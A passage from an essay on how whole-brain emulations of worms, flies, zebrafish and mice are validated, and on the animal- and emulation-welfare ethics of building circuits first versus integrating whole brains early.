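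The main obstacle was that the diagram leaves out the strengths of synapses and the electrical properties of cells. For decades, researchers could measure these only by placing electrodes on individual cells, with a practical limit of about three neurons at once, according to Asterisk. Modellers estimated the missing values by fitting their models to data. In the mid-2000s, a team at Hiroshima University used machine learning to find values that made a virtual worm react to a poke on the head as a real one does. The reaction couldn't test those values because the team had used it to choose them.

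OpenWorm, an open-source project that began in 2011, took many of its ion-channel values from other species. Its simulated neurons drive a simulated body, but Zanichelli and colleagues point out that the body sends no sensory signals back to them. Even a model of the whole animal can therefore leave a feedback loop open, as a driven test of a single circuit does.

The wiring also differs between worms. The 1986 diagram combined data from several worms, and later comparisons found that as many as 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age. A model that combines one worm's wiring with another's recordings may mix two somewhat different circuits.

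### What happens when one neuron is stimulated

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how the worm's neurons influence one another. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to light and glow when active. They held each worm still but awake, stimulated one neuron for up to half a second, recorded the others, and moved on to a new neuron every 30 seconds. Across 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6 percent, stimulating the first neuron changed the second's activity reliably enough to meet their strict statistical standard.

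They then checked whether the connectome could have predicted these responses. A signal can reach a neuron by many routes, so they simulated the whole network. They took synapse strengths from the connectome and inferred from gene expression whether each synapse excites or inhibits. Pairs of neurons with large predicted responses tended to have larger real ones, but across all pairs the predictions were worse than guessing the average response every time.

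Because the connection strengths may have been wrong, Randi and colleagues fitted the strength and sign of every connection to their own measurements, allowing only connections in the wiring diagram. The agreement improved but was still poor.

One reason is that neuropeptides don't travel along the wiring and can act on any neuron with the right receptor. The researchers repeated the experiment in 18 worms with a mutation that disrupts the release of neuropeptides and of chemicals such as dopamine. These worms had a smaller proportion of functional connections, and the wiring predicted their responses somewhat better. The clearest case was the neuron RID, which has only a few weak synapses onto other cells. Stimulating it activated three types of neuron that the simulation had predicted would not respond, and in the mutants those responses shrank or disappeared. The researchers also found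 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only in this way.

In the worm, some neuromodulators act as direct inputs to neurons, sometimes in less than a second. A whole-brain model that contains only the wiring lacks these inputs, as an isolated circuit does, so joining the parts does not restore them. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) maps the network of neuropeptide signalling, which has its own highly connected hubs. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm yet includes neuropeptides.

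The engineered worms used for the atlas may not have had typical nervous systems, because they crawled at 0.02 millimetres per second before the experiment, compared with 0.15 for normal worms. The simulation also relied on assumptions about timing and cell properties, which could explain part of the mismatch. But many pairs of neurons with a direct synapse between them showed no functional connection, and that evidence doesn't depend on the simulation. Neuropeptides may also matter less as fast signals in larger brains, where they have further to drift.

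The atlas gives validators thousands of small perturbation tests against which to check a model. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* presents a model of the neurons that control forward and backward crawling. The modellers stimulated the model's core neurons one at a time and produced a map of the responses to compare with the measured one. This comparison doesn't require a model of the whole worm, but it is harder to interpret without one, because the measured responses include signals that travelled indirectly through neurons outside the model. A mismatch might therefore mean that the model is wrong or only that it lacks one of these indirect routes.

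### What BAAIWorm was tested on

BAAIWorm (2024) is the most complete attempt so far to connect a worm's neurons, body and surroundings in a closed loop. It has 136 detailed model neurons, 96 muscles and a soft body that moves through simulated fluid. Those 136 neurons are about 45 percent of the worm's total, but Zanichelli and colleagues require 90 percent for a "whole brain" model.

Its makers worked from the parts upwards and tested it at three levels.

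- For single cells, they compared five model neurons with electrode recordings. The other 131 took their values from whichever of these five had a similar function.
- For the network, they compared how strongly pairs of neurons rise and fall together in the model and in the worm. The mean squared error was 0.076, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1.
- For behaviour, they checked that the virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical as real worms do.

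The network result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the modellers had adjusted the synapses to reproduce recorded activity. They also did not require each synapse to have the sign its transmitter would suggest, so a connection that excites in the worm could inhibit in the model. The model shows only one behaviour, steering a body up a chemical gradient, and many different networks could probably do that.

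The modellers also removed synapses, gap junctions and the branches of neurons from the model, and each change disrupted its activity and impaired forward movement. A complete perturbation test would also require making comparable changes in living worms and checking whether they are impaired in the same way.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu et al., 2024) simulates about 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses from a complete connectome of the adult fly brain. When a model neuron fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of each cell it connects to. The size of the change is the number of synapses between the two cells multiplied by a constant, W. A cell fires if its voltage reaches a threshold. Otherwise, the voltage leaks back towards its resting level.

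W has the same value everywhere in the brain and is the only parameter that Shiu and colleagues fitted. They set it so that when sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times per second, a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fires at about 80 percent of its maximum rate. The trained model of the fly's optic lobe has about a third as many neurons but 734 free parameters. Shiu and colleagues had very little room to tune their model to give the desired answers, so its correct predictions are stronger evidence for it.

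The model is severely simplified. Its neurons fire only when stimulated, it has no gap junctions, and neurons that release dopamine or serotonin simply excite their targets. Inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect, so the model can't reproduce any behaviour that starts when a constantly active neuron goes quiet.

The modellers tested two circuits, one for feeding and one for cleaning the antennae. They activated taste or touch neurons in the model and checked which cells responded against recordings from flies. They also silenced neurons in both the model and the animal, and used light to activate neurons predicted to trigger a behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, report that 91 percent of 164 predictions were correct.

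That is impressive for a model with one fitted number, but how much it shows depends on the mix of predictions. If four in five of the tested neurons had no effect on a behaviour, a model that always predicted "no effect" would score 80 percent. The tests also cover a small part of what a fly does. They don't involve sleep, courtship or learning, and the model couldn't learn anyway because its synapses are fixed. The model spans the whole brain, but the evidence for it comes from two circuits that biologists already understood quite well, and the modellers calibrated W on one of them.

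Including the whole brain did help in one respect, because Shiu and colleagues did not have to decide beforehand which neurons belonged to the feeding circuit. Had they done so, they might have omitted important cells. The model predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding, and experiments supported this. Another team later used the model to find the circuits that make a walking fly stop.

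### A virtual fly with a borrowed body

In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company had connected a brain of over 125,000 neurons to a body in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and that the fly performed several behaviours. Carboncopies, a non-profit that supports brain emulation research, says Eon's chief executive then seemed to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fruit fly.

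Eon then published a technical post explaining that it had combined existing models of the fly's brain and body. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, the post only sharpened neuroscientists' objections, and some accused the company of gross misrepresentation. They wanted to see data and to know how the brain could control the body when the model seemed to have no equivalent of a spinal cord. Kenneth Hayworth, who advises Eon and heads the Brain Preservation Foundation, was just as critical. He had told the company not to claim an upload "unless you had damn good evidence", according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*

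If a virtual fly has no nerve cord, lifelike walking is almost no evidence that its brain model is right. In a male fly, the nerve cord contains about 33,000 neurons and turns commands from the brain into coordinated leg movements. Without it, some other software has to move the legs, and such software can already produce lifelike walking without a brain model. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2025 model in which an artificial neural network, trained on the movements of real flies, makes a virtual body walk and fly realistically.

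As a simple control, the company could scramble the connections in the brain, keep the body and its leg controller unchanged, and rerun the demonstration. If the simulated fly still walked to its food and groomed itself, the connectome was contributing little. If its behaviour failed in the same way as that of real flies with particular neurons silenced, that would be evidence that the connectome contributes to the behaviour.

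### Predicting a zebrafish's brain activity

Larval zebrafish are transparent, so researchers can see activity in most of the brain. ZAPBench (2025) is a public benchmark made from a two-hour recording of more than 70,000 neurons in one fish, roughly 70 to 80 percent of its total. The fish's head was held still, but the fish could move its tail, and its attempts to swim changed what it saw. The task is to predict future brain activity from past activity.

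One team trained a neural network directly on the video of the glowing brain, using 70 percent of the recording from eight visual tasks. They tested it on unseen parts of those tasks and on a ninth task left out of training. The network did better than methods that follow individual neurons when it had only a short stretch of past activity, and about as well when it had a longer one. On the ninth task, it predicted the next frame better than frames further ahead. Training it first on recordings from two other fish did not help.

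ZAPBench provides a shared test on data the modeller hasn't used, which most of the field lacks. But a high-scoring model may be only a simulation, as may the network that predicts activity in mouse visual cortex. The zebrafish network receives no description of what the fish is seeing, and its output doesn't move a tail. The recording captures about one frame per second, while the fastest neurons fire around a hundred times more often, so the benchmark can't be used to check whether a model reproduces spikes correctly. The recording also lacks perturbation tests, so it can't be used to check whether a model reproduces cause and effect correctly.

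A similar project trained networks on recordings of 284 worms, and they could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate, by extrapolating from how the error fell as the data grew, that predicting about two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

The zebrafish benchmark should become more useful for emulation when researchers finish the connectome of the fish that was recorded. They could then build a model from its wiring, fit the model to part of the recording, and test it on the rest. The wiring and the recording would come from the same animal, unlike those used for the zebrafish eye-movement model.

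### Why a bigger simulation isn't a better one

In 2025, researchers simulated an entire mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. A run like this is an achievement in computing, but being able to hold and update that many neurons doesn't show that they behave like a mouse's.

The size and speed of a brain model don't measure its fidelity. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a whole mouse brain, with about 70 million neurons, needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One of the largest current graphics chips holds 288 gigabytes, so four to seven could store the model, although passing signals between the chips would be a bottleneck. A network with the same number of neurons and synapses but random connections would need about the same memory and run at about the same speed.

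A larger model can be harder to validate. Connectomes cover only a tiny part of the mouse cortex, so most of the wiring in a whole-cortex model has to come from statistical rules. Each added region brings more parameters, while the recordings that could constrain them still come from a few areas. A whole-cortex model does make it possible to test activity that spreads between areas, as the model of 32 macaque areas did. But it still lacks the thalamus, the brainstem and their modulators unless modellers add them, and children with a disconnected hemisphere show how much the cortex depends on them.

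### What validators lack

Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing models of worm, fish, fly, mouse and human brains on ten dimensions, each from 0 to 3. No model scored highly on all of them, and some features were absent from every model. The researchers also identified several gaps that make it hard to judge how good any of these models is.

There are no standard criteria for testing these models. The fly model's score is a percentage of correct predictions, BAAIWorm's is an error in a table of correlations, and the zebrafish network's is an average error in brightness. We can't tell from these scores which model is closest to its animal. Zanichelli and colleagues want a common set of tests covering activity, the behaviour of a simulated body, and responses to controlled perturbations.

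Perturbation data are scarce for animals other than the worm. Recording a whole brain without perturbing it would not make up for this, because the methods that Das and Fiete tested inferred false connections even from recordings of every neuron.

Neuromodulation is mostly missing from both the models and the data. Researchers have fluorescent sensors for a few modulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, but the zebrafish brain contains more than 100 neuropeptides. A modeller who included them all would have little data to check the model against.

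Finally, no recording covers more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once.

| Animal | Best coverage of individual neurons | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | About half of the nervous system | The body bends as it moves, which makes cells hard to track |
| Larval zebrafish | About 80 percent of the brain | Around one frame per second, with the head fixed |
| Fruit fly | Only part of the brain | Air-filled tubes scatter and distort light |
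| Mouse | About a million neurons, or 1 percent of the brain | Light can't reach deep tissue |

Faster methods cover less. A technique that detects voltage directly has recorded 25,000 to 33,000 neurons at over 200 frames per second, but only in one zebrafish.

Someone validating a complete model of the mouse brain would have to judge 99 percent of its neurons indirectly. A circuit of a few hundred neurons is easier to record in full, so in this respect validators can test a model of the circuit more strictly than a model of the whole brain.

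In May 2026, the Allen Institute, where one of the report's authors works, said that scientists expect full emulations of the zebrafish and fruit fly brains in three to eight years. Without agreed criteria, it would be difficult to tell whether that forecast had come true, and a claim of success might start an argument like the one over Eon's fly.

### Tests of activity and tests of skill

Linssen and Koene, both of Carboncopies, have proposed tests at two levels. They are thinking of a human emulation, but most of their reasoning also applies to animals.

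At the first level, a validator would test the network's activity by comparing how often neurons fire, how the gaps between spikes vary, how strongly the neurons' firing is correlated, whether particular sequences of spikes recur, and how the network responds to a stimulus. These tests can reveal faults in the software as well as in the biological model. For example, if a simulation's time steps are too large, neurons fire together when they shouldn't. This false synchrony fades as the steps get shorter, so a validator can detect the fault by rerunning the model with a smaller step.

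The second level consists of tests of behaviour and skill. For a person, these would include mazes, memory tasks, planning puzzles, language, manual dexterity and questions about private memories. The emulation should perform as the original does, even where the original does badly, so an emulation of somebody with dyslexia should have dyslexia too. A version of this test could work for flies, because even genetically identical flies have lasting individual habits, such as a tendency to turn left. An emulation of a particular fly should turn left about as often as that fly did.

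Passing tests of both behavior and neural activity is stronger evidence for a model than passing either alone, because each test can miss errors that the other catches. A model could walk correctly with the wrong internal activity, as a virtual fly with a trained controller does, or it could have realistic firing rates and correlations but be unable to find food.

Linssen and Koene acknowledge that no standard battery of tests exists at either level and that nobody has agreed what score is good enough. Some tests may overlap, and researchers generally can't tell what spikes mean. They regard even a comprehensive battery as necessary but not sufficient. They also warn that becoming an emulation might itself change someone's personality and goals, so they suggest testing soon after the emulation starts, before such changes affect the comparison.

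Only the second level requires a whole brain and some kind of body, which affects the order of work. A validator can apply nearly all the activity tests to a single circuit if the circuit has suitable input.

### Artificial tissue with a known answer

Nobody has a complete and correct description of any real brain, so a team that reconstructs a circuit from microscope images can't look up the correct wiring if the result behaves oddly. Carboncopies' *The Brain Emulation Challenge* tries to get round this by testing reconstruction methods on artificial tissue. Its organisers compare it to ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that gave computer vision researchers a common target.

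1. Software grows a virtual piece of tissue containing a circuit that performs a known function.
2. It generates the data that an experimenter might collect from such tissue, such as electron microscope images.
3. Entrants receive the data but not the circuit, and build a working model from it.
4. The organisers run the model and compare it with the original.

According to Carboncopies' *Meaningful operations in core neuronal circuits*, the most important part of the score is whether the reconstruction still performs the hidden function. Entrants also learn how closely their wiring and individual neurons match the true ones, and get a list of changes that would correct the wiring. One practice circuit has seven neurons and should fire when exactly one of its two inputs fires. Another stores seven patterns that represent places in a maze. Later levels add a few complications at a time.

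A method that fails on such simple tissue would be unlikely to work on a mouse, so the challenge is an easy way to rule methods out. Passing is weaker evidence, because the tissue contains only the mechanisms its designers know about and choose to include. Carboncopies says it is "almost certain" that some of its assumptions about how neurons encode information are wrong, and suggests thinking of the tissue as coming from a newly discovered species. If the tissue had no neuropeptides, a method could score perfectly and still miss what RID does in the worm.

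The challenge tests methods for building emulations rather than any particular emulation. It starts with small circuits and moves to larger ones, so it tests the methods in a parts-first order.

### Finding the fault in a model that fails

If a reconstruction of the seven-neuron circuit wrongly fires when both inputs fire, the entrant may have missed an inhibitory synapse, made one too weak, set a cell's threshold too low, or let the inhibition arrive a few milliseconds late. All four mistakes produce the same wrong output, so the circuit's behaviour would not show which one occurred. The list of corrections would reveal the missing synapse, and the checks on single neurons might reveal the low threshold. There is no such list for a model of a real brain, which has many thousands of neurons.

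Engineers often find faults by swapping parts. If an emulation had 100 circuits and exactly one was faulty, they could replace half of them with spares known to work and see whether the problem went away. Each round would halve the number of circuits that could be faulty, so they would need at most seven rounds. But someone must already have validated the spares, and early integration skips that step. The search also becomes much harder if two circuits are faulty, because there are 4,950 possible pairs.

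Errors can also cancel each other out. If one circuit sends signals at half their proper strength and the next amplifies them twice as much as it should, the animal's behaviour looks normal. If somebody corrects only the first circuit, the behaviour gets worse, and they may well conclude that the correction was a mistake.

Supporters of early integration have a reasonable answer to some of this. Modellers can read the activity of every simulated neuron, so they don't need to rely on behaviour. They can compare each region's activity with recordings from the animal and look for the region that deviates.

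Feedback makes that comparison misleading. Suppose two regions, A and B, excite each other. The model of B is perfect, but the model of A produces 2 percent too much activity when its input is correct. B passes on 90 percent of any deviation it receives, and A passes on all of it, so the loop gain is 0.9.

| | Deviation in the joined model | Deviation with recorded input |
|---|---|---|
| Region A (faulty) | 20% | 2% |
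| Region B (perfect) | 18% | 0% |

In the joined model, both regions look about equally bad, and a modeller who tried to repair B would damage a good part. Feeding each region the recorded activity of the other is a driven test of a component, and it shows that the fault is in A. The modeller needs this test even after building the joined model, which shows that the error matters but not where it is.

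In the worm, the simulation of the whole network disagreed with the measurements, but that mismatch could have had many causes. Randi and colleagues narrowed them down by refitting the connection strengths, which helped only a little, and then by disabling one kind of signalling in living worms. The fly model's 15 or so wrong predictions would need similar work. Each could come from a misidentified transmitter, a missing gap junction or the assumption that every synapse has the same strength, W. Changing W to correct one prediction might make others wrong.

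In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed doing this systematically for the worm by perturbing its neurons in living animals to work out how each one turns inputs into outputs. They expect this to take thousands of hours of experiments. It would provide a separate test for each of the worm's 300 or so neurons in an intact nervous system.

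## What the evidence means for a parts-first research order

When researchers emulate a mouse or human brain, the order of work determines what they can test at each stage and whether living animals or emulations risk being harmed.

### Who argues for what

The best-known welfare argument comes from Sandberg's 2014 paper on the ethics of emulation. Under his principle of analogy, as BioEdge reports it, researchers should treat an emulation as though it might have the original's mental life, so if pinching a living mouse's tail is cruel, pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail is too. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg calls this a "better safe than sorry" strategy, because he expects no agreement on whether software can suffer and no easy way to prove it. He suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving pain systems out of the model.

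*Can software suffer?* (2014), a summary from the journal's publisher, reports that Sandberg also asks how we know whether an emulation is accurate enough to be a worthwhile scientific tool. This question connects welfare with validation, since any suffering in an emulation too inaccurate to learn from would serve no purpose. But the principle of analogy only covers how researchers should treat an emulation once it exists, not what they should build first.

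In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) would delay systems that might have moral interests, including whole brain emulations, until people have worked out how to treat them ethically. In 2022, they proposed Access Monitor Prevent, a strategy for preventing suffering in software.

1. Access: developers may create a digital system that might be conscious only if a series of small changes could in principle turn a normally functioning human into it without altering how the system functions. No single change may replace more than a tenth of the system.
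2. Monitor: developers track the system's internal states.
3. Prevent: they keep it out of any state that goes with suffering in humans.

The first condition rests on a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher David Chalmers, in which scientists replace a person's neurons one at a time with equivalent chips while she looks at a red apple. If her experience changed from red to green between two neighbouring stages, the scientists could make her experience flicker between the colours by switching back and forth between those stages. Yet she would go on reporting an ordinary red apple, because her brain would still function in the same way. It seems implausible that a rational person could fail to notice such a change, so the final system, if it is conscious, probably has experiences much like hers.

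Developers would need indirect evidence for the first condition, such as experiments and computer models showing that each artificial neuron works like a biological one. They could not test it directly by building the intermediate systems, because that would mean creating systems whose experiences were still in doubt. Gathering the indirect evidence would validate components before running the whole, although the components are neurons rather than circuits.

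The strategy also conflicts with Sandberg's suggestion of deleting the pain centre. Deleting it from an emulated human brain would break the series of function-preserving changes, so the human case would no longer be evidence of what the emulation felt. In its basic form, the strategy doesn't cover animals. A mouse emulation that might be conscious would fail the first condition because no such series connects it to a human.

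Niikawa, Hayashi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Brain Organoids and Consciousness*, apply a precautionary principle to organoids, which are small pieces of neural tissue grown in a laboratory. They would treat an organoid as conscious if treating it as unconscious might harm it. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, thinks several competing institutions would protect emulations better than a single central authority.

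None of these is an argument for emulating circuits one at a time. Researchers who do propose an order of work give scientific reasons for it. Sandberg and Bostrom would start with the retina, and Zanichelli and colleagues with whole small animals. The welfare case for the parts-first order combines Sandberg's principle with the premise that a lone circuit feels little or nothing. This is plausible, because some theories say that consciousness needs a "global workspace", which makes information available to many brain systems at once, and a lone circuit has no other systems to share information with. But organoids are isolated too, so isolation by itself doesn't remove the need for caution.

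A separate objection is that partial emulations could speed up AI development long before anyone had a whole one.

### Four orders of work

| Order | What researchers can validate | What they cannot validate | Where the welfare risk falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate circuits first | Cells, synapses and the activity a circuit produces by itself | Responses to normal input, and loops through other regions | Mostly on animals killed for their tissue |
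| Circuits driven by recorded input | Responses to natural input and to perturbations, in the states recorded | How a circuit's output affects its later input | On animals with implants or fixed heads, and on emulations if the circuits are large |
| Whole small animals first | Loops, behaviour, and which biological details matter in that species | Anything specific to mammals | On worms, fish and flies, and on emulations of them |
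| Early integration of a mammalian brain | Sleep, waking, behaviour and other properties of the whole | The activity of most neurons, and often which part caused a failure | On faulty emulations, and on mammals used for recordings |

A parts-first order poses little risk to emulations, but it can use many animals. A crab has only one stomatogastric ganglion, so a study that compared 115 ganglia with and without their modulatory nerve used 115 crabs. Experimenters usually can't return isolated tissue to the animal.

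Driven tests need fewer animals, because any number of modellers can reuse the same recording. They also require more planning. Mapping destroys the tissue, so researchers must record first and choose which signals to record before they know the wiring. If modellers later redraw a circuit's boundary, they may lack recordings of the signals that cross the new one and need another animal.

The same sequence limits replacement tests. A model based on one mouse's connectome can't replace a circuit in that mouse, because the mouse is dead by the time the map exists. It would have to replace a circuit in a second mouse with somewhat different wiring, so a poor result might come from the difference between the animals instead of an error in the model. Replacement tests also shift the risk from an emulation that might suffer to an animal that almost certainly can. A faulty model of the hippocampus,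 for example, could send bad signals into a living mouse and cause a seizure.

How much that matters depends on how people deal with uncertainty. Someone who gives an emulated mouse a one in ten chance of being able to suffer, and decides by expected suffering, would accept the same distress in up to ten emulated mice to spare one living mouse. Someone who applies Sandberg's principle strictly would count emulated and living mice equally. The first person has more reason to prefer early integration to a long programme of replacement tests.

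The principle also weakens a common justification for the animal experiments. Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one* describes the argument that these experiments are worthwhile because researchers could later experiment on emulated brains instead. If emulated mice deserve the same treatment as living ones, replacing living mice prevents little harm unless the emulations suffer less, for instance because they receive virtual painkillers. The project may also fail, and then the experiments would not have spared any other animals.

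Starting with whole small animals is close to what Zanichelli and colleagues call a "detail-first" strategy. They want researchers to collect activity, wiring and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish and flies, and to find out by experiment which details an emulation needs. Meanwhile, other teams would develop cheaper mapping for mammals and ways to infer how neurons function from their structure. The cost of mapping small brains has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish.

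This strategy doesn't rule out testing parts. A team emulating a fly could still check the optic lobe by itself before connecting it to the central brain. If the whole emulation then misbehaved, the team would have one less region to suspect. The strategy's main weakness is that its results may not transfer to larger brains. A fly has no thalamus or layered cortex, so a successful fly emulation can't show that a model of the loop between thalamus and cortex is right. And if neuropeptides matter less as fast signals in larger brains, a modeller might give a mouse emulation a detail that only the worm needs.

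Under Sandberg's principle, researchers should treat an emulated fish as they would a living one. If fish have less capacity to suffer than mice, emulating a fish raises less concern than emulating a mouse. But insects and fish take little computing power to emulate, and a very large number of emulations could outweigh a low level of concern for each one.

Early integration of a mammalian brain is most useful if the important errors come from interactions between regions. It also lets researchers start with crude models of every region and improve those that matter most, without perfecting circuits that turn out to be unimportant. However, experimenters can record only about 1 percent of a mouse's neurons at once, and finding the fault in a failed whole often requires testing its parts. Those tests need recordings from many brain regions, so early integration also requires experiments on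 living animals.

### An illustration with a mouse brain

The following sequence is an illustration, not a published plan. It starts with vision because the eye provides a clear first input.

1. **Cells and synapses.** Modellers predict how neurons and pairs of neurons respond in a slice, with and without added neuromodulators. They compare the predictions with measurements they did not use for fitting.
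2. **The retina.** They show the model a film and compare its output with spikes recorded from the retina's output neurons.
3. **The visual relay in the thalamus.** The model receives recorded spikes from the retina, recorded feedback from the cortex and measured levels of modulators. Experimenters silence the visual cortex in living mice, modellers remove the cortical feedback from the model, and both then check whether the relay's responses change in the same way.
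4. **A patch of visual cortex.** The model receives recorded input from the thalamus and a sample of other regions. It has to predict activity in resting mice, in running mice and in mice with one type of inhibitory neuron activated, without any change to its settings.
5. **The relay, the reticular nucleus and the visual cortex joined together.** These models now exchange signals, while recordings continue to stand in for the rest of the brain. Modellers test whether the loop generates the same rhythms as in the mouse, and whether a brief disturbance dies away at the same speed.
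6. **The cortex, the thalamus and the brainstem regions that release modulators.** The test is whether this assembly moves between sleep and waking by itself, and whether its modulators rise and fall as they do in the mouse.
7. **The whole brain, the spinal cord and a simulated body.** Modellers test behaviour, learning and the effects of drugs.

Stage 5 is the first stage that can be tested only in a larger assembly. At stage 3, the recorded feedback from the cortex already contains any rhythm that the loop was producing, so a model of the relay could follow that rhythm perfectly without being able to help generate it. The same is true of the model cortex at stage 4. A replacement test could close the loop in principle, but present electrodes can't carry enough signals to and from so many neurons.

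The assembly at stage 5 is still far smaller than a whole brain. If it fails, modellers can measure its loop gain and go back to stages 3 and 4 with a stricter target. For instance, if the gain is 0.8 and the tolerable deviation is 5 percent, the part's error would have to be below 1 percent.

Starting elsewhere in the brain would give a less convenient sequence. The hippocampus receives signals that have already passed through much of the cortex, and showing a film to an eye can't substitute for them. Driven tests would depend on recording the fibres that lead into the hippocampus. If researchers couldn't record enough of these fibres, they might need a larger assembly even for the first test of the hippocampus as a circuit.

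The cost of mapping also favours starting with parts in the mouse. Schons cites a Wellcome Trust estimate for a complete mouse connectome of $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for human proofreading. The mouse brain has 70 million neurons, so proofreading alone would cost $100 to $300 per neuron. At that rate, proofreading a circuit of 100,000 neurons would cost $10 million to $30 million, plus the cost of tracing the branches that enter and leave it.

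The Wellcome Trust report estimated that the whole project would take up to 17 years, and according to the McGovern Institute, researchers expect a mouse map to take another 10 to 15. Anyone who wants to integrate a mouse brain sooner will have to fill in most of the wiring with statistical rules. In the meantime, researchers can put circuits whose wiring is already mapped through the earlier stages.

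### Does realistic input make a fragment more like a brain?

In parts-first research, giving a part realistic input and neuromodulators makes the test more informative but weakens the reason for thinking the test is harmless.

The tentative case that a child's disconnected hemisphere feels little or nothing rests on its slow waves. If modellers supplied an emulated hemisphere with recorded signals from the thalamus and the effects of the neuromodulators active during waking, it should produce waking activity instead of slow waves, so that case would not apply to it.

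One reply is that a fragment fed recorded input can't influence its surroundings, or even the regions it seems to be communicating with, because the recording continues regardless of what the fragment does. If suffering requires interaction, a test that uses replayed input may be safe even when it is realistic.

This reply is weaker than it appears. If the fragment is perfectly accurate, starts in the right state and receives exactly the signals the original received, then by the substitution argument its activity will match the original's at every moment. Opening the loop changes only what would have happened if the activity had been different. A person watching a frightening film can't influence it but can still be frightened. The comparison is imperfect because the viewer's brain has all its internal loops, but it shows that unresponsive input from outside doesn't prevent feeling.

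Some philosophers would still say the open loop matters. If a state is painful because of everything it would cause in different circumstances, then a fragment connected to a recording lacks many of the necessary causes and effects. Others think only the activity itself matters. No test of the fragment could settle this, since both sides predict the same spikes.

A better reason not to worry about a small patch of visual cortex is that it lacks almost everything else in the brain, including any memory of what came before the test and any regions that could make an experience unpleasant. But this reason gets weaker as the fragment grows. An entire cortex and limbic system (regions involved in emotion and memory) driven by a recording of the brainstem would also have an open loop, but it would lack very few of the parts that people expect to matter for suffering.

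Sandberg's principle is hard to apply to these cases because it relies on comparing an emulation with its original. An emulated retina can be compared with a real retina, and an emulated mouse with a real mouse, but an emulated cortex that receives replayed thalamic activity it can't influence has no natural counterpart. A cautious researcher might compare a large fragment with the whole animal, which would mean giving the fragment much the same protection as the animal.

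Modellers can reduce the risk by adding only the context that a test needs. There is little reason to suspect that an emulated retina feels anything, even when it receives fully natural input. For a cortical fragment, modellers could use a ten-second recording from a calm mouse resting in the dark. That would leave the model untested in fear and pain, the states in which errors matter most for welfare. Testing those states would require recordings from frightened or injured mice, which would shift the harm back to living animals.

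### When the whole brain is faulty

Early integration carries the opposite risk. Supporters want to use it to expose errors that tests of parts would miss, but those errors would occur in a complete, running emulation that might be conscious. Gizmodo quotes a warning that the first conscious machines could have all kinds of functional deficits and experience them, with nobody to represent them on any ethics committee.

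Bradley and Saad describe a fictional case in which a company in 2080 builds an emulation called Emma from scans of thousands of volunteers, with many of her settings averaged across their brains. At first her processing has little coherence. The company adjusts her by trial and error for the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, until her state resembles dreaming or psychosis. By then she plausibly has emotions and a disjointed stream of conscious thoughts. She begins to think coherently after the equivalent of about another million years.

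Bradley and Saad use the scenario mainly to discuss the ethics of making AI systems safe, and it is neither evidence nor a forecast. But it shows how much faulty experience a trial-and-error approach could involve. The company had already emulated flies, mice and monkeys, but this did not spare Emma. Testing separate circuits might have helped. Very different settings can produce the same rhythm, so the average of several working sets may not work at all. A modeller could discover that in one circuit without running a whole brain.

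Many faults would probably not cause suffering. An emulation whose neurons never fired would presumably feel nothing, and one in a continuous generalised seizure would probably be unconscious. The more worrying faults would leave most of the brain working. For example, the brain's natural opioids are neuropeptides that dampen pain, so an emulation that reproduced the pain pathways but left out neuropeptides could feel ordinary touches or minor injuries more intensely than a real animal would.

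Virtual morphine, the obvious remedy, can't act on a model that omits opioid receptors, so the modeller would have to know what its effect should be and program it directly. Monitoring for suffering is unreliable too, because researchers learn which patterns of activity go with suffering by studying normal brains, and a faulty emulation might suffer while showing a different pattern. It might also be unable to show distress if the fault affected the parts that control its simulated body.

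It may be hard to decide what to do with a faulty emulation once it exists. Sandberg told Live Science that flawed scans might produce brain-damaged emulations that people would have a duty to look after. MercatorNet quotes his argument that if doctors may not let a human in the same condition die, researchers may not switch off the emulation, and they could end up with a large number of emulation "patients". Linssen and Koene want clear rules on who is liable for defects that arise during uploading. They also warn that running an emulation for a long time with too little fidelity might damage it, which is a problem for any plan to start with a crude whole brain and refine it as it runs.

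Testing the parts first reduces the total risk only if the whole-brain runs it prevents carry more risk than the circuit runs it adds. Suppose a mouse emulation has 100 circuits and 40 faults, and tests of single circuits would find 24 of the faults. If finding each fault in the whole brain takes five runs, testing the circuits first prevents 120 faulty whole-brain runs and leaves 80. But testing each circuit ten times requires 1,000 circuit runs. If we measure a run's risk as the chance of suffering multiplied by its likely severity, testing the circuits first reduces the total risk only if a circuit run carries, on average, less than 12 percent of the risk of a whole-brain run.

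That condition seems easy to meet for single cells, a retina or a small patch of cortex. It is less clearly met for large fragments with realistic input. The calculation also leaves out the living animals used in the circuit tests. The example treats every fault as equally harmful, but a modeller could improve the tradeoff by concentrating on circuits that control pain, fear and arousal, where a mistake would do the most harm in the assembled brain.

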